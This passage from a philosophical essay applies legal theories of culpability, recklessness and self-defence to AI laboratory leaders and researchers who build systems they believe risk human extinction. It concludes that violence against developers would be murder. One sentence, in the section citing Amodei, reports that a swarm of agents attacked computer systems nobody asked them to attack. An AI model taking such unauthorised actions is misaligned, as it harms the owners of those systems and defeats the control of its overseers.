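The legal scholar Kenneth Simons analysed such cases in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver has individualised knowledge if he goes through a junction aware that he will hit the pedestrian in front of him. A company has statistical knowledge if it starts a large construction project, confidently predicting that some workers will be injured. Simons observes that the law treats acting with individualised knowledge as much harder to justify, though the reason is difficult to explain. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, draws a similar line. It would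 limit this kind of knowledge to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place.

The road builder doesn't know who will die, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a man who leaves a bomb in a railway station doesn't know either. Perhaps what matters is that the builder is certain that someone will die only because so many people use his road. If a billion small firms each served one user with the same chatbot, no firm would be certain of harming anybody, but as many people would die as if one firm served them all. It would be strange if merging the firms made their managers culpable, since each user would face the same risk and get the same benefit as before.

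But scale can also make it culpable to ignore a tiny risk to each person. Imagine a company that has sold a million bottles of water and learns that one of them contains a deadly poison, but can't tell which. Each buyer's risk is one in a million, which people accept every day for small conveniences. The company is plainly culpable if it keeps quiet to save the cost of a recall. Checking one bottle might not be worth the trouble, but a single warning protects every buyer. A firm with a billion users is often in this position. A safeguard that costs ten million pounds comes to a penny per user, and if it would prevent half of the 100 deaths, managers who know this and refuse it to protect their profits have no good excuse.

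On the culpability account, managers are not culpable merely because they are statistically certain that their product will harm someone. Their culpability depends on whether the facts, as they believe them to be, would justify the remaining risk. A road builder can justify that risk more easily than many AI firms can, because most of the people who die on his road chose to use it and benefited from it. A chatbot's victims may include people who have never used one, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster whose script the chatbot wrote. The firm would have to justify that harm by the benefits to other people.

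### Is aiming at death always worse?

The Code's ranking implies that a developer who aimed at deaths is always at least as much at fault as one who accepted a risk of them. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* extends Antill's case against that ranking.

The usual defence of the ranking is that a person who needs his victim dead will look for ways round any obstacle, whereas a fence around the victim can stop someone who merely tolerates the risk. The article replies that how people respond to obstacles is only part of what matters. Many people who kill on purpose do so as a last resort and would have taken another way out, even a burdensome one. The article calls this disposition an "avoidance commitment". A callous person lacks it, because he won't accept even a small inconvenience to spare someone's life.

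Its main examples are women who killed abusive partners after looking for help and finding none, and Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Chauvin had other ways to make the arrest. The article argues that many of the women showed more concern for human life than he did, although the law treats intentional killing as the more serious crime.

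The comparison is persuasive, but partly because it involves abuse. If a man reluctantly shoots a stranger for money to pay for his child's operation, and would have taken a loan if a bank had offered one, it is much less clear that he is better than a reckless killer. Ferzan has also defended the Code's scheme. According to Antill, she finds in it a coherent "choice conception" of culpability. On such a view, it is natural to think that choosing a death is worse than choosing a risk.

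The concept of avoidance commitments is useful for assessing AI developers even if the wider argument fails. One can ask whether a developer would switch to a safer method if it meant a month's delay. His firm's past decisions may be better evidence of this than his opinions about the future of the species. A successionist who delays a release to fix a dangerous flaw has shown more concern for other people than a colleague who finds successionism repellent but releases the model with the flaw unfixed.

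The ranking could matter to liability when defenders can choose whom to harm. Suppose the police can avert a threat by detaining either of two culpable people, one who reluctantly planned a death and one who could not be bothered to prevent it. On Arneson's principle that fault forfeits first, they should detain whoever is more at fault. That is the planner under the Code's ranking, but it may be the other person under the argument from avoidance commitments.

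## The laboratory leader who gives odds of catastrophe: recklessness

In a case Alexander calls Involuntary Russian Roulette, Deborah loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and mixes the revolver in a bin with nineteen unloaded ones that look the same. She then picks one at random, points it at somebody and pulls the trigger. The chance that she has picked the loaded gun is one in twenty, and the chance that the bullet is in the firing chamber is one in six, so her victim has a 1 in 120 chance of being shot.

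Deborah will probably only frighten her victim. She would have to do the same to 83 strangers before the chance of a death passed one half. But she is a culpable aggressor whether or not the gun goes off, because she intends to pull the trigger, believes that this imposes a 1 in 120 risk of death, and knows of nothing that would justify the risk.

Deborah's culpability depends on what she believes about the guns. In a variation, she believes that all twenty are toys and that she is only playing. The bullet, the bin and the odds are the same, but she is an innocent aggressor because she believes there is no risk.

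A laboratory leader who says that AI may well cause a catastrophe, and keeps building it, resembles the first Deborah in that he believes the danger is real but does not claim to be certain of the harm and need not want it. If he is at fault, it is probably for recklessness.

### One kind of fault or four

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan argue that recklessness is the only kind of fault. Simons explains in his 2010 review, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, that they ask only how likely the person thinks the harm is and what reasons he has for risking it. Someone who knows that he will kill sees the highest probability of harm, and someone who kills on purpose has one of the worst possible reasons. Neither needs a separate category, because each takes a risk that his reasons do not justify.

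If they are right, there is no moral gap between a developer who is certain that his model will kill and one who thinks that it may. The two differ in how likely they think the deaths are, and a worse reason or a larger death toll could make up for a lower probability. So a leader could not defend himself by saying that he is merely reckless.

Simons doubts that the reduction works, and one of his examples concerns purpose. Kim and Larry each want to kill the same man. Larry shoots at point-blank range. Kim wants a challenge, so she fires her only bullet from across the room, with a 30 per cent chance of success. Simons asks whether she is much less culpable than Larry, as the difference in odds would suggest. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that killing for sport is a worse reason, which makes up for the lower probability. But if Kim stood across the room only because she couldn't get any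 closer, most people would still blame her about as much as Larry, because she is trying to kill the man. This suggests that trying to kill someone adds to culpability in a way that the odds do not measure. If so, the leader is less culpable than the odds alone would suggest when he is compared with someone like Kim, because he is not trying to kill anybody.

Simons takes another example, about knowledge, from the legal scholar Leo Katz. A driver is rushing sick people to hospital. In one version he has five passengers and can save them only by running over a pedestrian, who is certain to die. In the other he has one passenger and runs a 20 per cent risk of killing one pedestrian. Each choice saves five lives for every expected death, but the certain killing is much harder to justify. Simons concludes that knowledge differs from recklessness in kind as well as in degree. Similarly, hardly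 anyone would let a laboratory kill 40 million people to save 200 million, but some would let it run a risk with the same expected losses and gains.

Alexander and Ferzan recognize part of this difficulty. They imagine a tunnel that is worth building although a few workers will probably die, and then Sam, who lives beside the site and cannot be moved. He has a rare condition, and the noise of the drills is certain to kill him. They allow that it may be permissible to spread a risk over many people when it would be wrong to concentrate it on one. This is a concession, because a formula based only on odds and reasons has no obvious way to distinguish the two cases.

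Simons also thinks that consent partly explains why it is permissible to impose some risks. People accept very small risks from their neighbours, or would if they knew the facts, which is why a man who drives carefully for a trivial reason does nothing wrong. Nobody has asked the public whether it accepts a risk of extinction, and it is hard to argue that people would accept one, since they disagree about both the danger and the benefits.

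Simons agrees with Alexander and Ferzan on two points that count against possible defences of the leader. First, the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness requires a "substantial" risk, and a leader might say that a fraction of one per cent is not substantial. Simons would drop that requirement, or at least make an exception for people who have especially bad reasons. Second, people can be reckless even if they care about those they endanger. In an example from the book, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, of whom she is very fond, and kills him. Her grief doesn't show that she was not reckless, because recklessness depends on the choice she made. Likewise, a leader who has children of his own and lies awake worrying about what he is building may be no less reckless.

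These criticisms weaken the claim that all fault is recklessness, but not the claim that recklessness is a kind of fault. Ferzan's condition for liability includes recklessness as well as purpose and knowledge, so a reckless killer with no justification or excuse can lose his rights even if he is less to blame than a murderer.

### What the leaders' figures cover

Several heads of leading laboratories have publicly assessed the risk of catastrophe from AI. For the question of fault, what each estimate covers matters more than who gave it. In February 2025 the head of one laboratory put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent. In July the head of a second declined to give a number, because it would suggest a precision that nobody has, but said that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. In September the head of a third put the chance that things would go really badly with AI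 at 25 per cent.

In October 2023, the first of these leaders had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate combined the risks from failures of the AI systems themselves, misuse by people or states, and conflict that AI might set off. In May 2023, the heads of several laboratories had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gave no odds.

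Only one of these figures clearly refers to human extinction. "Really badly" could also describe a war or a lasting dictatorship. A 25 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people gives an expected toll of 25 million, while a 25 per cent chance of extinction gives two billion. A listener who assumes the leader means extinction when the leader means such a war would overstate the leader's estimate of expected deaths by a factor of 80.

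The figures are also estimates of the risk from AI in general, not of the risk that the speaker's own laboratory adds. A seismologist who puts the chance of an earthquake at 25 per cent imposes no risk on anyone. Laboratory leaders differ from her because they help to cause what they predict, but the total risk does not show how much they contribute to it.

A laboratory's added, or marginal, risk is the difference between the total risk if it carries on and the total risk if it stops. This depends on how the laboratories' dangers are related. If five laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 7.8 per cent, so each adds about 1.8 percentage points. But if all five use the same method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is fatal whoever uses it, then each adds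 nothing, because the total risk stays at 10 per cent when one laboratory stops and the other four carry on.

It would be odd if five laboratories could together impose a 10 per cent risk of extinction while nobody imposed any of it. Alexander's account can avoid this result in some cases, because a culpable aggressor can be someone who intends to assist another culpable aggressor by aiding or shielding him. A leader who publishes a dangerous method, knowing that reckless competitors will use it, could be culpable for helping them even if his own model adds nothing to the risk. But if the five laboratories work in secret without helping one another, and each leader is sincerely convinced that the others will carry on without him, then perhaps none of them is culpable for the shared risk under Alexander's test.

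### Whether a figure shows a belief

Alexander's test concerns what a person believes, and a public statement is only evidence of that belief. A leader may have reasons to exaggerate. Talk of catastrophe makes his product sound powerful, attracts researchers who care about safety, and may encourage regulations that his company can afford and smaller competitors can't. He also has reasons to play the danger down, since investors, customers and regulators are listening. Nobody can tell from the odds he gives which pressure is stronger.

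The leader may also have no settled belief to report, and may simply give an interviewer a number that seems about right. If the interviewer had asked for the chance that every human being would die in the next thirty years, the leader might have given a much lower number.

Alexander and Ferzan hold that a person can be culpable without having the exact risk in mind. Simons illustrates their view with a driver who runs a red light with a vague sense that it is dangerous. On their view, she is aware of whatever dangers she would have named if she had thought for a moment. So a leader who calls AI "risky" without giving odds can't avoid culpability by keeping his thoughts vague. But Simons objects that there may be no fact about what the vague thought contained. The driver deserves severe punishment if she half-believed that she would kill a pedestrian, and very little if she half-believed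 that she would dent a parked car. If her unease had no such definite content, the theory doesn't determine how much punishment she deserves.

The objection applies strongly to AI, because a leader's unease might be about fraud, mass unemployment or extinction. A leader who has given a figure has answered the question that Alexander and Ferzan would put to the driver. But their method requires an honest answer, and a figure given in public may not be honest.

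A laboratory leader's conduct is often better evidence of what he believes than the odds he gives in public. If he gives his board the same figure in private, plans his company's safeguards around it and turns down profitable work because of it, he probably believes it. Someone who gives 25 per cent in an interview but approves plans that make sense only if the danger is negligible would be reckless if he believed his figure, but might merely be careless with words if he did not. An outsider will usually find it difficult to tell which.

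A leader's estimate might also change, from 20 per cent one year to 5 per cent the next, after a safety method has worked better than he expected. Alexander judges a person by his beliefs about the act he intends, so the lower figure applies to what the leader does now, and the old interview is evidence only about his earlier acts.

Some leaders also say they will stop before they build anything truly dangerous. Alexander (2021), in *Culpably Creating the Conditions of Justified Acts*, discusses a case that bears on this promise. Al knows that if he goes to a certain bar, he may meet Bill, lose his temper and kill him. Alexander denies that Al is culpable merely for risking his own future bad choice, partly because the estimate of the risk would keep changing as Al saw that Bill was absent, sorry or smirking, and no one of these moments is the obvious one at which to judge him. By the same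 reasoning, a leader whose present model is harmless is not yet culpable because he might be tempted to release a lethal one in two years. He becomes a culpable aggressor once he intends to release it whatever the tests show. But this reasoning does not help him if training the present model is itself dangerous, or if other people could steal it.

### Half a percentage point

Suppose a laboratory leader thinks that the chance of human extinction from AI is 10 per cent if his laboratory continues and 9.5 per cent if it closes, so he believes that his laboratory adds half a percentage point to the risk.

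That is a risk of 1 in 200 for each person alive. Among eight billion people, the expected toll is

8,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 40,000,000.

The 1 in 200 risk to each person is three-fifths of the 1 in 120 risk Deborah imposes. But she imposes hers on one person at a time, and to reach the same expected toll she would have to point her gun at 4.8 billion people and pull the trigger once for each. In the earlier example of the poisoned water bottle, each buyer faced a risk of one in a million, and the company was plainly culpable for saying nothing. The leader believes he exposes each person to a risk 5,000 times as large.

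On Alexander's account, the laboratory leader would be far more culpable than Deborah if he had her reasons, because culpability depends partly on the size of the harm risked. Nobody may run a 1 in 200 risk of killing everyone for amusement or for a larger house. Nearly all the disagreement is about the leader's reasons. Deborah has no reason that could help justify her risk, while the leader may believe that his work will save lives, or that a less careful rival would take his place.

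The arithmetic also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. If Deborah worked through her 4.8 billion victims, she would almost certainly kill about 40 million of them. The leader's laboratory has the same average toll, but it will probably add no deaths at all, and if it does, everyone will die. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, will consider the leader's gamble worse, while someone who thinks, with Simons, that near-certain killing is especially hard to justify may consider Deborah's worse.

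The number of expected deaths also doesn't reflect who faces the risk and who stands to gain. Deborah's victims gain nothing from the risk she imposes. The leader exposes himself and his family to the same 1 in 200 risk as everyone else, so he isn't only endangering other people. This is some evidence that he considers the gamble worthwhile, but it doesn't make it justifiable. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger, taking turns with the gun, is still reckless towards the stranger. The leader also bears only one part in eight billion of the total danger, while his share of the profits may be very large.

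Deborah's odds follow from the number of chambers and guns, whereas the leader's are a judgement about something that has never happened, and a small error in that judgement changes the result greatly. If he believes that closing his laboratory would raise the total risk from 10 to 10.5 per cent, because worse people would take its place, he thinks that keeping it open protects people. He might still be wrong about the facts, but on Alexander's test he has not chosen to endanger anyone on balance. Two leaders who both say "10 per cent" in public could therefore be in opposite moral positions, and their interviews would not show it.

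If the invented leader has no good reason for what he does, however, he would meet the part of Ferzan's condition that concerns his state of mind. He would still not meet the rest, because Ferzan also requires that killing be the defender's only way to survive, and killing him, like killing any developer at a desk, would save nobody. The other laboratories account for 95% of the danger he believes in, and regulators could close his own without anyone attacking him. Killing him would therefore be murder, even on the view of self-defence that is least sympathetic to reckless people. Alexander leaves open whether a defender may use deadly force even on Deborah, whose finger is on the trigger.

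### When the chamber is empty

The leader may also be mistaken about the risk. Suppose he believes his system adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, but the system is in fact incapable of hurting anyone.

Alexander thinks the leader is just as culpable if the system turns out to be harmless. *Culpably Creating the Conditions of Justified Acts* distinguishes culpability, which depends on what the person believes when he acts, from wrongfulness, which depends on how things turn out. Deborah is equally culpable whether the chamber is empty or full. The leader may have wronged nobody, but if nothing he believes would justify the risk, he is as culpable as he would have been if the system had killed everyone.

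This fits Alexander's general view that a risk is always relative to what somebody knows. To a person who can see where the bullet is, the chance that Deborah's gun will fire is either zero or one. A critic objected that, on this view, someone who walks a high wire between two buildings takes no risk unless he falls. Alexander accepts this in the sense that someone who knew everything would put the chance of a fall at either zero or one, but the walker's own estimate still makes him brave or foolish. The view looks less strange for AI than for high wires, because no record of past cases shows how often advanced AI causes extinction, so a leader's 0.5 per cent can only describe how confident he is.

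Liability is harder to establish than culpability here, because a person loses the right not to be harmed only where the harm would avert a threat, and a harmless system poses none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the culpability account as a view about people who pose an unjust threat. On that description, the leader is not liable to any defensive harm if the system is harmless. Ferzan's view is broader. *Justifying Self-Defense* (Ferzan 2005) discusses a woman who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. The man kills her, and it turns out that the bullet was in another chamber. Ferzan thinks the man was justified in this case, which McMahan calls Roulette.

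As McMahan reports her argument, whether the right of self-defence applies at all depends on whether the aggressor is in fact culpable, while whether the force is necessary and proportionate depends on what the defender believes, even if he is wrong. This is attractive for the same reason as her later clause 1b, since an aggressor who forces someone else to guess bears the consequences of that guess.

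McMahan replies with a case that looks the same to the defender. A villain has persuaded a woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment on altruism, in which she must load a gun with a blank and point it at a man, another participant, who will pretend to be terrified. The villain has persuaded the man that she is a psychopath who makes people play Russian roulette. The blank is really a live bullet, though not in the chamber that would fire. The man has the same evidence as in the Roulette case, so the law must give him the same advice, but on Ferzan's view he is justified only in the Roulette case.

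The reply shows that Ferzan's view can't guide the person who has to decide, but it doesn't show that the two women have the same rights. One knowingly risked a man's life and the other was deceived, so it is reasonable to think that killing the deceived woman wrongs her more. Ferzan can say that the man who kills the deceived woman is excused, but he will learn only afterwards whether he was justified.

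McMahan's second example is more damaging. A woman in a bad mood is about to give someone a sharp pinch. He thinks she is trying to kill him, fails to notice that he could walk away, and hits her so hard that she dies. On Ferzan's 2005 view, as McMahan reads it, her culpability gives him a right of self-defence, and because he believes his force is necessary and proportionate, he is justified even if his beliefs are unreasonable. McMahan finds this incredible. It would give defenders no reason to check their beliefs about anything except the other person's guilt.

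The case of AI shows why the checking matters. Someone who has read that a leader gives high odds of catastrophe might persuade himself that the leader is about to kill him and that only violence can prevent it. Both beliefs would be false, and the second would be false even if the system were dangerous. It would be very hard to defend a view on which the leader's recklessness made such beliefs a justification for violence. Ferzan's later condition avoids at least part of this result, because its first clause requires that killing the aggressor really is necessary to save the defender's life.

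Her second clause does not fill the gap, for the same reasons that it does not cover an academic who predicts succession. A leader who publishes his odds may frighten people, but the public needs to know what those who build AI think of its dangers. If honest warnings made people liable, leaders would have a reason to keep quiet.

McMahan prefers to say that the man in the Roulette case acted reasonably and is fully excused, but was not justified, because there was no reason to kill the woman. He admits that this sounds odd. It also leaves a puzzle about the woman. If she had pulled the trigger on the empty chamber, everyone would say that she did something seriously wrong, beyond frightening the man, although she put him in no danger. McMahan suggests that her bad intention might explain this, but that explanation fits the laboratory leader less well. The woman means to expose her victim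 to a risk of death, whereas the leader means to build a useful system and accepts the risk as a side effect. Alexander's explanation covers both, because it requires only an intention to do something one believes to be unjustifiably risky.

### Culpability for what?

If a harmless person can be liable because she is culpable, we need to specify what she must be culpable for. McMahan gives the example of a pedestrian crossing a road while every approaching driver poses a very small risk to his life. One of the drivers is lying to his wife on the phone. He is culpable for the lie, but it would be absurd to say that this makes him liable to the pedestrian's defensive force. McMahan proposes, on Ferzan's behalf, that a person is liable if she is culpable either for an unjust threat or for attempting one. He then tests this proposal with a case called Basement Window.

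A woman intends to kill you, and you have secretly replaced her bullets with blanks. She attacks you in an alley, fires, and keeps firing in confusion. A second attacker, unconnected to her, takes aim at you from a tiny basement window. You are not a good enough shot to hit him through the window, but if you shoot the woman, she will fall in front of it and block his line of fire. She is culpable for attempting to kill you, and killing her is the only way to save your life. The proposal seems to permit killing her, even though you know that she is harmless.

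McMahan then changes who is at risk. The second attacker might be aiming at a stranger while the woman shoots blanks at you, or the other way round. If her culpability is what justifies killing her, these changes should make no difference. Nor is it clear why the attempt has to be in progress. She might have thrown down her gun a moment ago, made her attempt yesterday, or tried to kill somebody else last year. McMahan goes further in his other article of 2005. If people who have made culpable attempts may be killed for the benefit of others, it is unclear why surgeons may not kill them for their organs.

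He does not offer this as a refutation. His own intuition is that you may shoot the woman in the alley, and he says he doesn't know where to draw the line after that. He argues that liability has a clear basis as long as it depends on responsibility for a threat, because if somebody must be harmed, it is fair that the harm should fall on the person who made it unavoidable. That explanation doesn't apply when there is no threat.

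Ferzan and Alexander answer differently. Under Ferzan's 2012 condition, the aggressor is not wronged by force "intended to repel the perceived attack". This does not cover shooting the woman in the alley, because you know her attack is harmless and are using her body as a shield against someone else. Ferzan's reason for siding with the man in the Roulette case supports this limit, so it is not just a matter of wording. The roulette player has to bear the burden of his mistake because she forced him to guess. In the alley you do not have to guess, because you know the woman's gun holds blanks. She also has nothing to do with the danger from the window, so her culpability has put no burden on you that you could now pass back to her.

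Alexander disagrees with his co-author and accepts that the woman may be used. He thinks that a person who has done something culpable and has not been punished for it may be used as a means of protecting others, provided that she suffers no more than she deserves. This neatly answers McMahan's question, because the lying driver deserves very little, so nobody may kill him, while a would-be murderer deserves a great deal. But it also makes time and place irrelevant, so it seems Alexander would have to let the surgeons take a kidney from an unpunished attempted murderer, if losing a kidney is no more than he deserves. It also lets private citizens decide what other people deserve, which most societies leave to courts for good reasons.

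Arneson takes a middle position. He thinks culpable people should be harmed before others only if they are culpable with respect to the evil that someone is trying to prevent. This excludes the lying driver and last year's murderer, though Arneson acknowledges that the justification for this limit is unclear.

The same dispute can arise with two laboratories. Suppose that one leader recklessly releases a system that he believes to be dangerous but that is harmless. An unconnected laboratory releases a system that is attacking hospitals. The authorities could stop the attack by seizing the first laboratory's computers, which would ruin its leader. On Ferzan's account, his recklessness doesn't make him liable to this, because the seizure would not repel anything he has done. The authorities may still have a lesser-evil justification, as they would for seizing an innocent person's computers,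 and they would owe him compensation. Alexander could say that the leader's recklessness weakens his complaint and perhaps removes his claim to compensation.

Ferzan's answer is better here. The first leader should pay a fine or lose his licence for his gamble, and the size of that penalty should not depend on whether a different laboratory causes an emergency in the same week.

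## The researcher who joins to make AI safer: good faith and justification

Deborah has no acceptable reason for pulling the trigger. Many people who work on frontier AI think they have a very good reason for taking a risk, because they believe less careful people would take a larger one if they stopped. Suppose a researcher accepts that AI may kill everyone but joins a leading laboratory because she expects a worse one to lead otherwise. She acts in good faith. On the culpability account, that is not enough to show that she isn't culpable, because a person can sincerely believe things that would not justify her actions even if they were true.

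### "Someone else will build it"

Joe Carlsmith gives one of the fullest statements of the argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, who studied philosophy, was about to join the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a disaster. He did not think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The only justifications he found viable appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway.

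Carlsmith would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. But he thought the world was better off with Anthropic than without it, because a leading AI company is well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publish what it finds and set an example. He was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also noted that a fair comparison has to consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing without the company.

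Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues along similar lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. His middle way is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that investing in safety is no longer enough, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He therefore wants the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

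In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the theory that the existence of a company run this way could lower the total risk from AI. He rejects the idea that AI is like a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the people who build it can change the odds. He also admits a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that such a company draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate, as thezvi thinks they are.

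### Two points less

Suppose the researcher believes the chance of human extinction from AI is 20 per cent if she and her colleagues stay out, and 18 per cent if they take part. With eight billion people alive, that difference is 160 million fewer expected deaths. If she is one of a thousand colleagues who contribute equally, her share is 160,000.

On Alexander's test, the researcher is not a culpable aggressor, because the facts as she believes them would justify what she does. This holds even if she is wrong about them and the laboratory is making things worse.

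The total doesn't show which risks she helps to create, though. She may think that taking part will cut the risk from rival laboratories from 20 to 15 per cent, while her own laboratory will add a new risk of 3 per cent. She is then helping to impose 240 million expected deaths in order to prevent 400 million. Her case differs from turning the trolley onto the workman, who gains nothing when it turns, because the same eight billion people face both risks and each person's chance of being killed falls from 20 to 18 per cent. A better comparison is a vaccine that kills a few of the people who take it and protects many more from the disease. Nobody's prospects get worse, so she doesn't need the wide margin that a lesser-evil justification requires.

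Nobody can refuse to live in a world with advanced AI, however, the way an adult can refuse a vaccine. A person who objects to the gamble taken by the researcher's laboratory still has a complaint, though a weaker one if the alternative is a larger gamble by somebody else. The researcher also has to compare joining with what would happen if she stayed out. The laboratory would probably hire somebody nearly as good, and she might do more for safety as a government inspector, so her two points could shrink to almost nothing.

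### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morality

Alexander treats factual beliefs very differently from moral ones. The researcher's belief that rival laboratories test their models less thoroughly is factual, but if she thinks curing cancer is worth a slightly higher chance of extinction, that is a moral belief.

Suppose two doctors give a dangerous experimental drug to the residents of a care home. A forged form has convinced the first that the residents agreed. The second hasn't asked them, because he sincerely believes that old people have had their turn and that their consent does not matter. On Alexander's account, the first doctor is innocent because his act would be justified if the facts were as he thinks. The second is culpable despite his sincerity, because he is not mistaken about the facts and they do not justify his act.

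The researcher's case is harder to classify as a factual or a moral mistake. When she calls a rival "worse", she may mean that it skips safety tests, or that it belongs to an authoritarian state. Suppose she thinks her work will raise the risk of extinction from 20 to 21 per cent and lower the risk of a lasting world dictatorship from 30 to 20 per cent. Both estimates concern facts, but whether the trade-off is acceptable is a moral question, which she could answer wrongly even if all her probabilities were right.

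Philosophers disagree about whether a mistake of that kind excuses. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argues that it can. If a person does wrong because she does not know that it is wrong, he thinks we can blame her only if we can blame her for not knowing. She is to blame for not knowing only if she failed to inquire or reflect as she should have, and either knew she was failing or is to blame for not knowing that too. So she is to blame for the original act only if the chain leads back to an act that she knew was wrong. Rosen's example is a Hittite lord who owned slaves when hardly anyone questioned slavery. If the lord never knowingly neglected his duty to think about it, Rosen holds that he is not to blame for owning slaves.

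In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman argues that people can be blameworthy for a moral belief even if it didn't result from some earlier lapse. Her examples include a gangster who believes that loyalty to his Mafia family obliges him to kill innocent people. She thinks he is blameworthy for the killings however he came by the belief, because anyone who believes this doesn't care enough about his victims. By contrast, a woman who unknowingly poisons a guest because someone has filled her sugar bowl with arsenic may care about him as much as anyone could.

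Harman's explanation fits the gangster better than it fits the researcher. A researcher may have read every critic and care deeply about everybody alive, yet weigh a small chance of extinction wrongly against cures for millions of sick people. She doesn't obviously lack concern for anyone. On Rosen's view, she is blameless unless she was knowingly careless in her reasoning.

Culpability theorists have a reason to resist Rosen, because on their account blame determines who loses the right not to be harmed. Suppose a fanatic is about to shoot a girl for going to school, and sincerely believes that morality requires it. If his moral ignorance made him innocent, he would have as strong a right not to be killed as she has. A passer-by could then take her side only if there were some tie-breaker, such as the number of lives at stake, which few people could accept. Ferzan's clause 1a applies only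 to aggressors who have no excuse, so whether it covers the fanatic depends on whether moral ignorance is an excuse. Under Alexander's test he is still liable, because his own view of what is justified doesn't count. Quong reaches the same verdict without relying on blame. On his definition, as Alexander quotes it, an act can make a person liable if its permissibility, given the evidence, depends on false moral beliefs.

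So the culpability account has to hold people to a moral standard they may not share. Alexander's test does not supply that standard. Two philosophers could agree on exactly what the researcher believes and still disagree about her culpability because they disagree about what would justify the risk.

### One point more

In the second version, the researcher believes that her laboratory's work speeds up the race and raises the chance of extinction from 20 to 21 per cent, which adds 80 million expected deaths. She joins anyway because she expects great benefits. Amodei, for example, thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

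She can't claim credit for all of AI's benefits. If rivals would build dangerous systems without her, they would presumably also find the cures without her, so her laboratory's contribution is to bring the cures forward. Suppose the cures save 30 million lives a year and her laboratory brings them forward by five years. That is 150 million lives if humanity survives. She puts the chance of survival at 79 per cent, so on these assumptions the expected gain is 118.5 million lives, which exceeds the 80 million expected deaths.

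Counting years of life reverses the result. If a cure gives the average patient ten more years, the expected gain is about 1.2 billion years. If extinction would cost the average person 40 years, the expected loss is 3.2 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how easily someone can get the answer she wants by choosing what to count. Neither count includes the people who would never be born after an extinction.

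The gamble also benefits some people at the expense of others. A cancer patient with a year to live might gladly accept an extra one per cent risk of extinction for a better chance of a cure in time. A healthy ten-year-old is worse off, since she could wait for the cures. In the first version the researcher lowered everyone's risk, but here she raises the child's risk for the patient's sake, and neither the child nor the patient has agreed to it.

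A rule that nobody may impose any risk without the consent of everyone affected would stop buses from running. Societies usually settle such questions through elected governments, which decide where to build airports and which medicines to license, and are accountable for the results. A private laboratory has no such authority. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks among the main reasons for building AI, and says the decision deserves a more democratic process. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everybody. The laboratory could reply that governments know what it is doing and have chosen not to stop it. That is some evidence that the public accepts the risk, but it is weak if lawmakers do not understand the risk or the laboratory has lobbied against regulation.

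Benefits can therefore justify some risks to people who have not agreed to them, but only if the benefits are large and widely shared and there is no safer way to get them. The last condition is the hardest for the researcher to meet. Carlsmith thinks that even people who care only about themselves and the near future would probably do better if superintelligence came a few years later and more safely. If the researcher agrees, she is risking lives to get superintelligence sooner, and it is very doubtful that anything she believes justifies the extra point of risk.

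Some people might justify it by appealing to the far future. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If a researcher expects trillions of happy digital minds and counts their happiness equally with ours, a one per cent chance of killing everyone may seem trivial to her. Alexander's test judges her as if she were right that such minds would exist and be happy, but not as if she were right about how much their happiness counts. If killing people is a wrong that no number of happy newcomers can make up for, she is as culpable as the doctor in the care home.

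### Her motives

On Alexander's account, motives affect only the degree of culpability. Someone who joins purely for the salary but believes that her work will lower the risk to 18 per cent is therefore innocent. Someone who believes that she is raising it to 21 per cent, and has no adequate reason for doing so, is culpable even if she joined out of love for humanity, though perhaps less so than a colleague who believes the same and wants to get rich.

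This is hard to accept about the salary-hunter, who would presumably have taken the job even if she had believed the opposite. Alexander could answer that this shows something about her character, not about what she has chosen to do. She hasn't decided to endanger anybody, though she will have if her estimate later rises to 21 per cent and she stays for the money.

Money may also affect what she believes. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, while admitting that shareholders stand to lose money when the company chooses safety over profit. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom and family, and said he would keep the decision under review. In the comments on his post, an Anthropic employee wrote that he had never noticed his own shares influencing his decisions, and another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences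 them.

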